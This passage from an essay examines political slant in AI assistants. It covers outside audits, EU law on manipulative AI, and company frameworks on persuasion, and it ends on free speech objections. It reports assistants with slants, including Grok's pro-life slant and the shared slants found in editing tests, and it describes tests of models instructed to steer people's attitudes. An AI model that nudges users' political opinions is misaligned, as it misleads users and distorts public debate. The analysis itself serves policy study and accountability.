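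### Checking assistants for slant

Disclosure can't reveal a slant the company hasn't noticed, so outside audits matter. Researchers could trace Grok's pro-life slant to one sentence in the feature's instructions only because X publishes them. Companies also run their own tests. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes an evaluation of political bias and a rule that ChatGPT shouldn't hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) also covers measuring and preventing political bias in Claude. These tests are useful, but a company that chooses both the questions and the passing mark may miss slants its critics would look for.

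Auditors also have to decide what counts as a neutral answer. Giving both sides equal space is reasonable when the question is how landlords and tenants should share the cost of insulation, but misleading when the question is whether insulation reduces heat loss. Several auditors with different politics would probably be more convincing than a single official one, because a slant that all of them found would be hard to dismiss.

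Competition lets users leave an assistant they distrust, but rival assistants may have the same slant. In the editing tests reported in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, models from different companies had largely similar slants, possibly because their training data overlapped. Five popular assistants may therefore offer much less variety than five newspapers. Competition could also favor whichever assistant agrees with its users most.

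### What European law covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban would be hard to apply to a small, unintended slant, because a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the harm.

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the rest of the Act leaves the same gap. Companies that make general-purpose models have to document how they test them, but it is unclear whether they have to test for slants in edited text. Makers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale disinformation, but a slant made up of true or one-sided statements probably doesn't qualify. The paper's description of the Act as not yet in force is out of date. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview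 of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed in August 2026. The gap remains because it comes from what the rules cover.

The EU AI Act treats AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. A campaign's persuasive chatbot would probably fall into this category, but an assistant with an accidental slant would not. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments now in force, postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

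The disclosure rules are mostly in force. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry machine-readable marks. Systems released since 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, and older ones had until 2 December. People who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Tsirtsis and colleagues think this duty would rarely apply to a platform that only helps its users write posts.

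The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks, including risks to elections. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation clearly covers the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Most people use ChatGPT as a chatbot that doesn't necessarily search the web, and it is unclear how far the duties extend to those conversations.

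Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a court would count slanted editing as a risk under this law until someone shows that the editing affects public debate or voting. Much of the data needed to show this is available only to the companies. The designation could help because it will let approved researchers request OpenAI's data to study such risks. Even with that data, Tsirtsis and colleagues consider enforcement doubtful while large technology companies are resisting EU rules.

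### What AI companies have promised

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its policy for the most severe risks. The company said it would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

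Persuasion has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It defines levels of dangerous capability for the other three but not for manipulation, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch someone who uses ChatGPT to run 500 fake accounts, but it is less likely to catch a slight slant in ordinary answers, where no user is doing anything wrong.

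Anthropic divides the subject similarly. The thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy cover weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not persuasion. Anthropic says a separate compliance framework, written for regulators, covers harmful manipulation.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. Google DeepMind (2026) describes tests of manipulation that randomly assign people to a model told to steer them, a model without that instruction, or a comparison group without AI, and measure their attitudes and behaviour. A half-point shift across an electorate would probably fall well below the threshold, even if it decided a referendum.

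Google also argues against very costly security for models that reach this threshold, partly because the harm would develop at a "lower velocity" and society could defend itself. Evidence from real electorates supports this for now. But the argument holds only if opinion keeps changing fairly slowly, so Google would have to revisit it if AI started to change the opinions of whole populations within weeks.

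Company policies can restrict campaigns more directly. OpenAI bans political ads in ChatGPT and prohibits using its products to create or distribute campaign messages on a large scale. A rich campaign can get around these rules by training a freely available model to be more persuasive, but a tenants' group with no programmers probably can't.

### Free speech and existing opinion

Limits on AI persuasion also restrict people who want to persuade others and people who want to hear a good argument. A voter who asks a chatbot for the best case for independence isn't a victim. Because existing opinions don't have to pass the same tests as new arguments, these limits tend to favour whatever most people already believe. In 1972, for example, such limits would have helped to protect American support for laws against interracial marriage.

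This objection applies most strongly to accuracy rules, because somebody has to decide what is true. A chatbot that recommended antibiotics for stomach ulcers in 1960 would have been right, but it would have contradicted the scientific consensus. Political opponents can also misuse such rules. In 2016, an American federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates, partly because opponents could time their complaints to disrupt a campaign.

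An accuracy rule is easier to defend when a company applies it to its own assistant and users can choose another. But if most people rely on one assistant, the company's rule could silence an unpopular view almost as effectively as a law. Limits on length may also favour familiar ideas, even though they look neutral, because explaining a new proposal takes longer than repeating an old one.

The objection is weaker against a duty to disclose who runs a chatbot, because the chatbot can still be used to make any argument. It is weakest against delays, which restrict what governments do rather than what people say. Delays can still entrench existing opinion, permanently if they require a supermajority and temporarily if they require a second simple-majority vote. Couples who couldn't legally marry would have had good reason to object even to a temporary delay.
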